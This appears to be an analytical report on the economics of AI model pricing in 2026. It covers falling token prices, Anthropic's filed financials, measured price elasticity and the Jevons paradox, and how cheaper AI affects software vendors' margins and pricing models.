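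Anthropic charged about 1.5 times as much as OpenAI at the start of August and 1.9 times as much by early September. OpenAI's average price had fallen 38% since August 1 and Anthropic's 22%, which implies starting prices of about 77 cents and $1.15. Anthropic was holding its price better but getting a smaller share of the work as a result.

Part of the gap may come from Anthropic's customers using its large models more often. But list prices suggest that Anthropic also charges a premium. Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as GPT-6.1 Sol for all three kinds of token, though Woolf judges the two models to be roughly similar. Anthropic could hardly charge that much more if customers saw the models as interchangeable.

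Most spending still goes to the best models. Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra accounted for 69.5% of businesses' spending on AI models in October, up from 67.7%, according to Kharazian. Frontier models' share of usage fell to 45% in September, but they can still account for most of the spending because their tokens cost more. If both sets of figures define frontier models in the same way, frontier tokens cost about two and a half times as much as other tokens on average.

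A large frontier share is not strong evidence of pricing power, because customers may keep buying top models either for their quality or because those models are no longer expensive. The frontier group includes Sol, whose price OpenAI had cut by more than half since June. Kharazian adds that spending on customer service is growing and that this work suits cheaper, faster models. If most new spending goes to such work, the frontier share will probably decline.

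### Open-weight models as a limit on prices

Roytburg reports that only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform used open-source or Chinese models. This suggests that open-weight models are not taking most of the market.

It probably misses some indirect use, though. According to Sacra, the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. A company that pays for Cursor may therefore rely on a Chinese model without buying one. American hosting companies such as Fireworks also sell access to Kimi K3 and keep customers' data in the United States, which removes one reason to avoid the model. Software vendors, which choose models on behalf of thousands of customers, are more likely than the average business to switch to such a model.

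Open-weight models can also hold down other developers' prices even when their sales are small. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that the 80% price cut had made Luna cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. Ramp's data counts a customer who stays with Luna for that reason as an OpenAI customer, even though competition from DeepSeek helped lower the price.

This only partly supports Tabarrok's argument that cheaper models from the leading developers weaken the threat from open ones. The 3.6% figure supports him in one respect, because few businesses have left. But the developers kept customers partly by cutting prices, which is consistent with TechSpot's view. They are worse off if their costs fell by less than their prices.

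### Whether investors are paying for the cuts

Prices may also be falling because investors are covering developers' losses. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Epoch's summary, objected that AI companies subsidize their users and suggested that the measured fall in cost would be much slower if Epoch included the companies' losses. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) similarly argues that the market's lowest prices are below the cost of serving customers and that private lenders fund the difference. If so, prices could rise when that funding runs out.

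Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, can be used to partly test whether AI developers can hold their prices. Anthropic published it on October 26 and added third-quarter results on November 2. The figures in the table come from Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Sacra and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The second-quarter compute bill is calculated from the revenue and the ratio below it.

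| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's compute bill covers training new models as well as serving customers (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*). In the third quarter, the whole bill was only 58% of revenue, so on average Anthropic must have charged customers more than it spent on the computing needed to answer their requests. As recently as early 2025, by Lorica's account, it earned only about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute.

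The third-quarter loss is consistent with this because it includes $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin also excludes stock-based pay. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it can't have used much of its investors' money to hold down prices.

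None of these figures is a gross margin, and Sacra warns that dividing revenue by compute spending doesn't establish one. The share of revenue left after all compute spending, 42% in the third quarter, leaves out other direct costs, such as customer support, but treats training as a cost of serving customers. The title of Palazzolo's column in The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a much higher figure. It can't be the margin after all costs, which was 8% in the second quarter. If it is a gross margin for that quarter, serving customers cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion, less than a third of its compute spending, and most of the rest went to training and research. That is plausible for a company developing frontier models, but such a margin depends heavily on which computing the company classes as research.

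An average can also hide losses on some customers. Subscriptions made up 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, and a subscriber who runs agents all day on a flat monthly plan may well cost the company more than they pay. PitchBook's objection concerns the lowest prices on the market, which Anthropic generally doesn't offer.

### Lower prices and higher costs at Anthropic

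Anthropic also estimated that lower-priced new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. That is 3.4% of the roughly $17.6 billion in revenue it would otherwise have had. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used much more AI.

The 3.4% effect is much smaller than the 47% quarterly fall that Epoch measured, partly because it reflects only Anthropic's own price reductions. It probably leaves out customers who moved to a cheaper Anthropic model or to another company. The effect is also small because Opus 5.5 was on sale for only the last nine days of the quarter and Fable 5.1 for only the last month. The fourth quarter should show more of the effect of those cuts.

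The $600 million is larger relative to profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was about $2.5 billion, and the extra revenue, at the same costs, would have raised its adjusted margin from 15% to about 18%. This overstates the effect, because some of the cheaper models also cost less to run. Anthropic attributes the lower margin mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power that it rented at short notice, at much higher rates than it pays under multi-year contracts. If so, higher costs reduced its margin more than the loss of pricing power did.

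Anthropic plans to replace the expensive capacity with cheaper long-term supply, but has had to promise large payments to get it. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all on compute and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue ($67.8 billion). If demand were weak, Anthropic would have a strong reason to cut prices further, because machines it has already paid for earn nothing while idle.

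A subsidy could also reach customers through the companies that build data centers. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports Anthropic's warning that some of its partners depend on outside financing, and that tighter credit could delay the new capacity, shrink it or make it more expensive. If cheap loans are holding down the cost of computing, developers' margins can look healthy while their suppliers' lenders bear the risk.

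Anthropic's accounts don't settle the question for OpenAI, which made the deepest price cuts. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, according to audited results reported by the journalist Ed Zitron, verified by the Financial Times and cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Much of the loss may be research spending, and the results predate the 2026 price cuts, so they don't prove that OpenAI sells tokens below cost. But they show that OpenAI relied on investors' money in 2025 in a way that Anthropic did not in mid-2026. Yicai reports market rumors that OpenAI has lowered its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion.

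If OpenAI has been selling below cost, tighter funding could force it to raise prices, and software vendors that budgeted for another large price drop would face higher bills. Open-weight models would limit the increase for routine work, because their developers can't take back models they have already published.

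## Whether cheaper AI raises total spending

An AI developer that cuts its prices earns more revenue only if customers buy enough extra AI to make up for the lower price. Likewise, software vendors' AI bills grow only if their usage rises enough to outweigh the lower price. Usage grew many times over in 2026, but by autumn spending on two platforms that publish figures had almost stopped growing.

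### Elasticity and the Jevons paradox

Economists describe how strongly buyers respond to price with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in quantity bought for each 1% fall in price. Spending is price times quantity, so it rises after a price cut only if elasticity is above one. At exactly one, the extra purchases cancel out the lower price. Simple percentages mislead when prices change as much as they do in AI, so the calculations here use logarithms:

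elasticity = log(new quantity / old quantity) ÷ log(old price / new price)

new spending = old spending × (new price / old price)^(1 − elasticity)

The table applies the second formula to a customer who starts with a $100 bill.

| Elasticity | Bill after the price halves | Bill after a 13-fold price fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $71 | $28 |
| 0.8 | $87 | $60 |
| 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 1.2 | $115 | $167 |
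| 2 | $200 | $1,300 |

If average prices fell as fast as Epoch's fixed-performance cost, the difference between 0.8 and 1.2 would nearly triple the bill within a year.

People who expect cheaper AI to raise spending often cite the Jevons paradox. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) traces it to *The Coal Question*, an 1865 book by the English economist William Stanley Jevons. He observed that coal consumption soared even though Watt's steam engine needed less coal for a given task. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo saw the same effect in AI, because spending on language models had doubled although the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023. If both figures cover the same period, customers bought at least 20 times as many tokens, and the price elasticity of demand was at most about 1.3.

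In AI, the Jevons paradox would mean that total use of computing power rises as models need less of it per token. If a new model needs half as much computing per token, customers have to more than double their token use before total computing rises, so growth in token use alone doesn't establish a Jevons effect. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) shows that when competition keeps prices equal to costs, total computing rises only if elasticity is above one, the same threshold as for spending.

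### OpenRouter's figures for 2026

The platform OpenRouter published a study of the Jevons paradox in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), paid token use grew 44-fold between the weeks of January 5 and November 16. The average price per token fell 83%, and spending rose 7.6-fold. Elasticity over the whole period was about 2.2 by the formula above.

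Most of the growth in spending came early. OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, up to November 16. In the latest four weeks, customers used 39% more tokens than in the four weeks before, while spending growth rounded to zero. If 1.39 times as many tokens cost the same total, the average price must have fallen to 1 / 1.39 = 0.72 of its earlier level, a drop of 28%. Elasticity was then

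log(1.39) ÷ log(1 / 0.72) ≈ 1

Dividing 39% by 28% would give 1.4 and wrongly suggest that spending had grown.

The quarterly elasticity of 1.2 is slightly higher than this, and with a 28% price fall it would have raised spending by about 7%. OpenRouter may have averaged its quarterly figure differently or included stronger weeks. EconoTimes had earlier reported that paid token use rose 79% from October to November while the average price fell 39%, which also gives an elasticity of 1.2 and implies that spending grew 9%. On either estimate, customers were spending most or all of their savings on more tokens and adding little new money.

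The investor and writer Paul Kedrosky read the study more pessimistically, writing in *Chart of the Day* that elasticity was falling "ever closer to zero" (Kedrosky, 2026). The growth of spending had fallen to about zero, but elasticity was still 1.2. EconoTimes explains that a reading of 1 on OpenRouter's measure means lower prices leave spending unchanged. At an elasticity of zero, customers would have bought no extra tokens when prices fell, but OpenRouter's customers bought 39% more. The difference matters to an AI developer because a 28% price cut would reduce its revenue by 28% at an elasticity of zero and leave it unchanged at an elasticity of one.

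### Flat in the autumn, much higher over the year

Businesses on Ramp's platform showed a similar pattern. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a machine-written digest of a TechCrunch article, reports that their AI spending grew 42% in July but only 1.5% across August and September. Kharazian told Phillips that this was the first time usage had risen while spending stayed flat.

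Kharazian reported that spending rose 1.65% in October to a new peak, and the average price per token fell 21% in about a month. If both figures describe the same month, businesses bought roughly 29% more tokens and elasticity was just under 1.1. Elasticity in the autumn was therefore almost the same for two groups of buyers that overlap only partly.

Usage was still growing by more than 25% a month, but customers appear to be reaching a limit on how much they will spend. The median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee in October, only 93 cents more than in September, and the share of businesses paying for any AI rose by just one percentage point, to 56.8%. Spending per employee in the top 1% of firms grew faster, by 9% to $10,200 a month, but few other companies are likely to approach that level.

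In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) reports that token use on Ramp grew 11.1-fold while spending grew 4.7-fold. Between January 2025 and November 2026, by his count, usage rose 85-fold and spending 29-fold. He calculates an elasticity of 4.3 for Ramp, based on a 43% price fall. But his growth figures for Ramp imply that the price fell 58%, which would make the elasticity 2.8, still well above one.

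Tunguz's main counterexample to saturation is Anthropic. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 13.6 times as much as a year earlier. Its net revenue retention was 900%, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had the year before. Tunguz adds that quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132% after Opus 4.5 lowered the cost per task in November 2025, and infers that elasticity was well above one.

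That inference is doubtful because Opus 4.5 was also a new model, and some customers probably bought more because it could do work that earlier models couldn't. Anthropic's results later in 2026 don't fit a strong response to price either. Revenue grew 144% in the second quarter, before the summer's price cuts, and 47% in the third, when most of the cuts took effect. Competition from OpenAI may explain some of the slowdown, but if cheaper tokens had been the main cause of growth, revenue should have grown faster in the third quarter than in the second.

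Even 47% looks hard to reconcile with Ramp's flat August and September. Part of the explanation is that quarterly figures don't show changes within the quarter. Suppose a company earned $4 billion in each month of the second quarter, then $5.7 billion in July, August and September. Its quarterly revenue would be up about 42%, although its monthly revenue had not grown since July. Ramp's corporate-card data also miss the nearly half of Anthropic's revenue that, according to Tunguz, comes through direct enterprise deals and cloud marketplaces.

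Spending can stop growing and still be well above its level a year earlier. If spending on OpenRouter stayed at its November level until January, it would still be more than seven times the previous January's level. Investors who look only at the annual figure would notice the slowdown months late.

### What else changes when prices fall

Dividing the growth in usage by the fall in price gives the true elasticity only if nothing but price has changed. In 2026 companies were also adopting AI for more of their work, and models could do things they couldn't do before. The ratio includes the growth from these changes as if lower prices had caused it, so it overstates the elasticity. The error is largest when prices barely move, because a large increase in usage is then divided by a small fall in price.

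Suppose buyers have a true elasticity of 0.8, so a price cut alone lowers spending. Suppose also that adoption and better models add another 50% to usage every quarter.

| | Small price cut | Large price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price over the quarter | 10% | 50% |
| Total growth in tokens | 63% | 161% |
| Growth in spending | 47% | 31% |
| Measured elasticity | 4.6 | 1.4 |

In the example, measured elasticity drops from 4.6 to 1.4 although buyers respond to price exactly as before. OpenRouter's figures fell similarly, from 5.5 to 1.6, just as OpenAI and Anthropic began their large price cuts. The drop is therefore weak evidence that demand is saturating. A measured elasticity above one is equally weak evidence that price cuts raise total spending. It is above one in both quarters of the example, but spending would have grown by 50% if prices had stayed the same.

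Stored text also distorts the ratio. At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, a customer who sends a million new tokens pays $2. Suppose the customer switches to an agent that sends the same million tokens and also rereads nine million tokens of stored text, at $0.10 per million. The bill rises to $2.90 and the number of tokens rises 10-fold, so the average price falls from $2 to 29 cents per million. No price has changed, but the measured elasticity is 1.2, the same as OpenRouter's latest reading.

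The average price can also fall because customers choose cheaper models. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) cites figures showing that open-weight models handle 19% of enterprises' tokens but receive 4% of their spending. When a company moves routine work to such a model, the average price falls even if no seller cuts prices. If the company switches to save money and its usage stays the same, measured elasticity understates how much buyers respond to an actual price cut.

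According to Demirer and colleagues, the average price on OpenRouter stayed roughly constant in 2025, even though the cost of a given level of performance fell steeply, because buyers moved to more capable, more expensive models. Usage still grew rapidly that year. Since the average price did not fall, the ratio of usage growth to price decline has no meaningful value.

Using the fixed-performance cost would account for quality, but the result then depends heavily on whose tokens are counted. Dubach compares Epoch's 13-fold annual fall in cost with growth in token use. Usage grew 4.6-fold in a year on Google's service for developers, 6.7-fold across all of Google's products and about 27-fold a year on OpenRouter. With these numbers, the formula gives elasticities of 0.6, 0.7 and 1.3. Dubach notes that the comparison alone proves nothing, because Google doesn't sell its tokens at fixed-performance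 prices.

OpenRouter's paid figures also exclude a large part of the market, including subscriptions, direct purchases from AI companies, free models, reseller traffic and requests that customers make through OpenRouter using their own accounts with those companies. If a startup outgrew OpenRouter and signed a contract with Anthropic, the figures would show a drop in spending even if the startup's total bill had doubled. Kedrosky finds the flat spending of OpenRouter's users telling because they are mostly developers and others keen to have the newest models, but an insurer or a hospital may spend differently.

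### An estimate that isolates price

To separate the effect of price from other factors, researchers need to see the same product sold at different prices. Demirer and colleagues found this among companies that host the same open-weight model. Several hosts may charge different prices for the model on the same day, so differences in model quality can't explain why one host sells more tokens than another.

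The researchers used 32,539 daily observations from OpenRouter to estimate how the number of tokens each host sold per day varied with its price, controlling for its speed, its delay before answering and the length of text it accepts. Without controls for which model was on sale, the estimated elasticity was 0.55, which is too low because better models tend to have both higher prices and more customers. Comparing hosts of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. A stricter version, which also controlled for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, gave 1.11. Its standard error was 0.22, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5.

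Even if the elasticity for one host is 1.11, the elasticity for the whole market is lower. Suppose five companies host a model and one of them cuts its price by 10%. Its token sales rise by about 12%, but some of the extra tokens come from customers of the other four. If all five made the same cut, no customer would gain by switching, and total token sales would rise by less than 12%. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that their results count against the Jevons paradox in the short run.

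A discount in summer 2026 illustrates the same difference. *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, an OpenRouter analysis, found that two discounted OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, rose from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on the platform. Other developers' models lost 5.3 percentage points of share, about three quarters of what Terra and Luna gained. Much of the response to the discount, which OpenAI could reasonably have called enormous, was therefore a change in which developer supplied the tokens.

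The academic estimate also has weaknesses. OpenRouter's software often chooses the host automatically, partly on price, so some of the apparent price sensitivity comes from the software rather than from customers. The data cover only open-weight models in 2025. The researchers called their estimates preliminary, and the abstract of the later version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, doesn't mention the estimates.

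Day-to-day differences also can't capture slower responses. A company may build a new feature over the next year because AI has become so much cheaper, but it won't redesign its product the day after a 10% price cut. Demirer and colleagues accept that elasticity could be higher over such periods, and they consider the rapid growth in token use consistent with this. The short-run estimate is a better guide to how a price cut affects an AI developer's revenue next month than to the size of the market in 2028.

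### Fixed budgets and agents

Ordinary budgeting would produce an elasticity close to one. In Dubach's example, a bank has budgeted $2 million for AI contract review when token prices fall by 90%. The same money now pays for ten times as many reviews, but the budget stays at $2 million, since it would be odd to ask for more money because the product had become cheaper. The vendor sells ten times as many tokens for the same revenue.

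OpenRouter's study found that large enterprises tended to keep the savings from lower prices, while growing companies whose main product is built around AI tended to use more AI, according to a summary by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026). Overall elasticity therefore depends on how spending is divided between the two groups. If AI-based startups run short of money and cut back, elasticity could fall below one even if no enterprise changes its behavior.

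Agents could raise total spending even as prices fall. Dubach acknowledges that when inference is nearly free, developers may design products that call a model hundreds of times for each task, so that demand grows faster than prices fall. With agents that work without supervision, usage would also no longer be limited to working hours.

Ramp's data show little sign of unsupervised AI work so far. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) found that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions. He concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours. This doesn't firmly limit usage, because one employee can run many agents at once, but somebody still has to check what each agent produces.

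## What cheaper AI does to software companies' margins

When customers use an AI feature more, the software vendor pays more for inference, but its revenue under a flat monthly fee stays the same. Most online software never had this problem. A payroll system is expensive to write, but each additional user adds only the cost of a little storage and an occasional support call. Vendors could allow unlimited use for a fixed price and keep most of the money, an arrangement Asia Times compares to an all-you-can-eat buffet where refills cost the restaurant nothing.

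The same article cites a 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ, in which companies building AI products expected an average gross margin of about 52%. The usual figure for software is 70% to 80%.

### A $30 seat a year later

The gross margin on a seat is

gross margin = (price − hosting − AI cost) ÷ price

Suppose a vendor charges $30 a month for a seat and spends $3 on hosting and $9 on AI, more than the AI cost in the earlier $30 example. Its gross profit is $18, a margin of 60%. The table shows what could happen over a year in which the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold.

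| | Price | Hosting | AI cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $30 | $3 | $9.00 | $18.00 | 60% |
| Same feature, same use | $30 | $3 | $0.69 | $26.31 | 88% |
| Use grows tenfold | $30 | $3 | $6.92 | $20.08 | 67% |
| Same use, but rivals force the price down | $15 | $3 | $0.69 | $11.31 | 75% |
| Vendor moves to a new model that costs as much as the old one did | $30 | $3 | $9.00 | $18.00 | 60% |

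Use would have to grow 13-fold to cancel the whole saving. That could happen quickly if the vendor replaces a chatbot with an agent. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimates that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot. The margin in the example would be 78% with 5 times as many tokens, still well above where it started, but 21% with 30 times as many.

After the price cut, the vendor's gross margin rises from 60% to 75%, but its gross profit per seat falls 37%, so it needs 59% more seats to make the same gross profit. Gross profit has to cover programmers, salespeople and offices. If those cost $12 a seat, the vendor goes from an operating profit of $6 a seat to a loss of about 70 cents.

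### How much of the saving reaches customers

Economists call the share of a cost reduction that reaches customers as a lower price the pass-through:

pass-through = fall in price ÷ fall in cost

If use stays the same, the vendor's cost per seat falls by $8.31. If the vendor keeps all of that saving, its margin rises to 88%. If it passes all of it on to customers, the price falls to $21.69 and gross profit stays at $18, but the margin still rises to 83% because the same profit is a larger share of a smaller price.

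A cut to $15 is a pass-through of about 180%. Pass-through can exceed 100% because the original price was $18 above the vendor's direct costs, which leaves room for competition to push the price down by more than the saving on AI. A new company offering the same product now needs to charge only $3.69 to cover its direct costs, down from $12, so it can afford to sell at $15 if its other expenses are low.

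When use grows tenfold at an unchanged price, this formula gives a pass-through of zero, but customers still benefit because they get ten times as much for the same fee. The vendor keeps only $2.08 of the $8.31 it would otherwise have saved, which shows that a vendor can give away most of its savings without changing its price.

A software vendor can pass on savings only if its AI developer charges it less. In March 2026, Gartner forecast that running a trillion-parameter model would cost developers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, but that developers would not pass all of the savings on to enterprise customers. A 90% fall over five years is about 37% a year, far slower than Epoch's 47% a quarter. But Gartner's forecast is for a model of fixed size, so it leaves out the savings from small models that match older, larger ones. Epoch's figure includes those savings. It is also based on the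 prices users pay, so it already reflects whatever savings developers passed on.

Software vendors tend to pass much of a fall in AI costs on to their customers when rivals can buy the same cheap models. Any vendor can use GPT-6.1 Sol at the list price, so a cut in that price lowers costs for all of them, and a vendor that keeps the saving risks losing customers to rivals that lower their prices. A vendor can keep more of the saving if it cuts costs in a way that rivals can't copy, such as by training a small model on its own customer records.

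A December 2025 survey of 109 companies, which Candy and Harrison reproduce, provides some evidence that competition influences the price of AI products. Asked for their top three reasons for changing those prices, 39% of the companies included competitive pressure and 28% included changes in model providers' prices. The survey doesn't show whether prices rose or fell, and a model provider's price cut may also affect a vendor indirectly, when a competitor responds to it first.

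Switching costs reduce how much of the fall in AI costs software companies pass on to customers through lower prices. Suppose a company with 100 seats could save $15 a month on each by moving to a rival, or $18,000 a year. If transferring records, reconnecting other systems and retraining staff would cost $45,000, the move would take two and a half years to pay off. The existing vendor could probably keep this customer with a discount much smaller than $15, or none.

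Activant's *Software is Dead* (2026), an investor's essay, uses Oracle's database business as a precedent. Free relational databases appeared in the mid-1990s, but Oracle largely kept its enterprise customers because switching was difficult, they trusted the company, and it sold the database together with business applications. Companies that built on the free alternatives mostly sold to smaller customers or served new uses. If AI follows the same pattern, vendors will have to cut prices more for new and small customers than for a bank that has run its accounts on the same system for 20 years. But Oracle's rivals still had to pay people to adapt and support the free databases. AI may lower that expense, so the precedent could overstate how well incumbents can defend their prices.

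A software company may have no saving to pass on if its customers insist on the newest model. A legal research service might have to keep upgrading because its customers compare it with competitors on difficult cases, while a tool that sorts support tickets probably would not.

### Margins at Shopify and Figma

Shopify sells merchants software for running their shops, as well as payment processing and other services. Its subscription business is closest to the example. In the second quarter of 2026, according to Shopify's *Form 8-K* (2026), subscriptions brought in $802 million and had direct costs of $163 million, for a gross margin of 79.7%. A year earlier, the figures were $656 million and $121 million, for a margin of 81.6%. If direct costs had grown only as fast as revenue, they would have been about $15 million lower.

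When Shopify reported third-quarter results in November, its finance chief, Jeff Hoffmeister, attributed another fall in subscription margins mainly to additional AI spending on Sidekick, an assistant for merchants, partly offset by savings in customer support. Morningstar's *Shopify Squeezed by AI Compute Costs, Pre-Holiday Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) also reports that he attributed the decline since the previous quarter mostly to hosting, as Shopify had added capacity for the Black Friday weekend and improved its search and the reliability of its storefronts. Shopify published no figure for either AI or ordinary hosting costs. If AI also produced the support savings, its net cost was lower than the spending on Sidekick.

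OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting prices during that quarter, but Shopify's AI spending still rose as more merchants used Sidekick. This resembles the case in the example where use grows, although a move to more expensive models would also have raised spending.

Shopify's company-wide margin is a poor guide to the cost of AI. It fell from 48.6% to 47.7% in the second quarter, but subscriptions account for only a little under half of the drop. The rest came from the faster growth of merchant services, which have a much lower margin, even though that margin rose slightly, from 37.9% to 38.4%.

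Shopify's profits have grown despite its lower margins. Gross profit from subscriptions rose 19% in the second quarter. In the third, operating expenses grew 16% while revenue grew 32%, which lifted the operating margin from 12.1% to 15.2% (Rijo, *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x*, 2026). The shares still fell nearly 10% on the day, after subscription gross profit and the value of goods sold through Shopify both missed analysts' forecasts (EconoTimes, *Shopify Shares Fall as GMV and Subscription Gross Profit Miss Forecasts*, 2026).

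AI had a larger effect at Figma, which makes design software. Its gross margin fell from roughly 92% early in 2025 to 86% in the third quarter, then held steady in the fourth even as more people used its prototyping tool, Figma Make. Fortune (2026) attributes the decline to the cost of running AI at scale.

In the second quarter of 2026, Figma's revenue grew 48% to $370.1 million while its gross profit grew 40% (Figma, 2026), so its gross margin fell. If the margin was about 90% a year earlier, it fell to about 85%, and direct costs more than doubled. The margin was already down to 86% in late 2025, so most of the decline probably happened before 2026.

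Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, said on the company's earnings call that the quarter was also the first full one in which it charged for AI. The new charges may have helped stop the decline, but cheaper models could have too. Figma's shares fell about 16% after the results. The Next Web's *Figma grew 48% and raised its outlook* attributed the fall to worries about the expense of building and running AI. Only the running costs affect gross margin, because companies normally record the cost of developing new AI features as research and development, which is subtracted after gross profit is calculated.

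### Cursor and the accounting of AI costs

The coding tool Cursor, which depends much more heavily on AI, had a gross margin of −23% in the quarter ending in January 2026, according to The Information. It spent $1.23 on direct costs for every dollar of revenue. By April the margin was slightly positive. Sacra attributes the improvement to Cursor's own Composer model and to sending more requests to cheaper models. Cursor thus cut its costs by changing models rather than waiting for one supplier to lower its prices.

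The average hides a large difference between customers. Cursor makes a gross profit on large enterprises but loses money on individual developers. Cursor would find it hard to charge those developers more, because its suppliers also compete with it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's $200-a-month Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute. Cursor can't match that offer for long while it buys tokens at list price. According to The Decoder, it is developing its own models partly to depend less on such suppliers.

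The next table shows each company's direct costs per $30 of revenue, for comparison with the $12 of hosting and AI costs in the example. The Shopify figures cover only subscriptions.

| | Direct costs per $30 of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify, second quarter of 2025 | $5.53 | 81.6% |
| Shopify, second quarter of 2026 | $6.10 | 79.7% |
| Figma, early 2025 | $2.40 | 92% |
| Figma, fourth quarter of 2025 | $4.20 | 86% |
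| Cursor, quarter ending January 2026 | $36.90 | −23% |

Even if AI caused the whole cost increase at Shopify, a 13-fold fall in AI prices would add less than two percentage points to its subscription margin, assuming it used the same amount of AI. On the same assumptions, Figma would gain about five and a half points. For a company like Cursor, the price of AI can determine whether it makes a gross profit.

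These margins are not strictly comparable, because companies have some freedom in how they classify AI costs. The Information reports that some startups, such as Cursor, record part of their inference spending as marketing. If the vendor of the $30 seat moved $3 of its $9 AI bill into marketing, its gross margin would rise from 60% to 70% without changing its operating profit. The same caution applies to ICONIQ's 52%, which averages the expectations of companies that may count costs differently.

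Broader figures for listed companies don't isolate the effect of AI either. Candy and Harrison examined 172 software and related companies and found that median margins for earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization and for free cash flow had risen by 6 and 9 percentage points since interest rates began to normalize. Both margins depend on salaries and marketing as well as the direct costs of the product. A company that hired fewer people could have improved both while its gross margin fell.

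Many vendors also began paying for AI before they charged for it. In a 2025 survey cited by Candy and Harrison, 70% of software companies had launched AI features, but only 41% of those were formally charging for them. Another 33% were testing ways to charge, and 26% weren't charging at all. When a vendor starts charging for a feature that was free, its margin can recover even if AI prices haven't changed, so a rising margin doesn't prove that cheaper AI caused the rise.

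### List prices in 2026

If competition were making software companies pass on their savings from cheaper AI, business software prices should have started to fall. The evidence for 2026 consists of individual price changes rather than an official price index, and it doesn't show whether prices rose or fell overall.

Asia Times cites a tracker that counted more than 1,800 changes to prices and packages among 500 large software companies in 2025, or about 3.6 per company. The year before, it counted 339 in a sample seven times larger, or roughly one for every ten companies. So large an increase suggests that the tracker's methods or coverage also changed. The count includes price increases, price cuts, and changes that only moved features from one plan to another.

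Google did lower some prices. It cut its premium AI plan from $250 to $200 a month in May 2026, and in June it halved the price of its entry plan to $4.99 while doubling the storage. But these are consumer subscriptions. Google also tightened usage limits on its Gemini models, then partly reversed the change after complaints, so a heavy user could have paid less each month and received less.

A bill can also rise without any increase in the monthly fee. Replit, which sells an AI tool for building software, began charging by the effort each job required and later released a more autonomous agent. Some users who had been spending $200 a month reported bills of more than $1,000 in a week. An index of monthly fees would not capture that increase, or the benefit to customers when a vendor adds an AI assistant at no extra charge.

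## Charging per user, per use or per result

Under a flat monthly fee, Replit would have had to absorb the cost of its heaviest users itself.

Software vendors charge for AI in three main ways. Under per-user pricing, the customer pays a fixed fee for each person with access. Under per-use pricing, the customer pays for the amount of work the AI does, measured in tokens, actions or credits. The vendor sets how many credits each type of work uses. Under per-result pricing, the customer pays only when the AI completes a defined task, such as resolving a support request.

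| | Who bears the cost of heavy use | Who gains when AI gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Per user | The vendor | The vendor, until it lowers the seat price |
| Per use | The customer | The vendor if the price per credit is fixed, the customer if it follows the price of the model |
| Per result | The vendor for long or failed attempts, the customer for a larger number of cases | The vendor, until it lowers the price per result |

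### Why agents weaken the link between seats and value

The number of users is a reasonable measure of a program's value to a company when people do all the work in it, because a company with twice as many users probably gets about twice as much out of it. But Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software* that one employee may have an agent do a handful of tasks a month and another may have it do thousands, yet each counts as one user.

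AI agents can also reduce the number of seats a customer needs. For example, a support team with 100 seats at $100 each pays $10,000 a month. If agents take over half the cases and the company keeps only 50 seats, the vendor loses $5,000 a month even though its software does as much work as before. At $0.50 per resolved case, the vendor has to bill for 10,000 resolved cases a month to recover the lost revenue.

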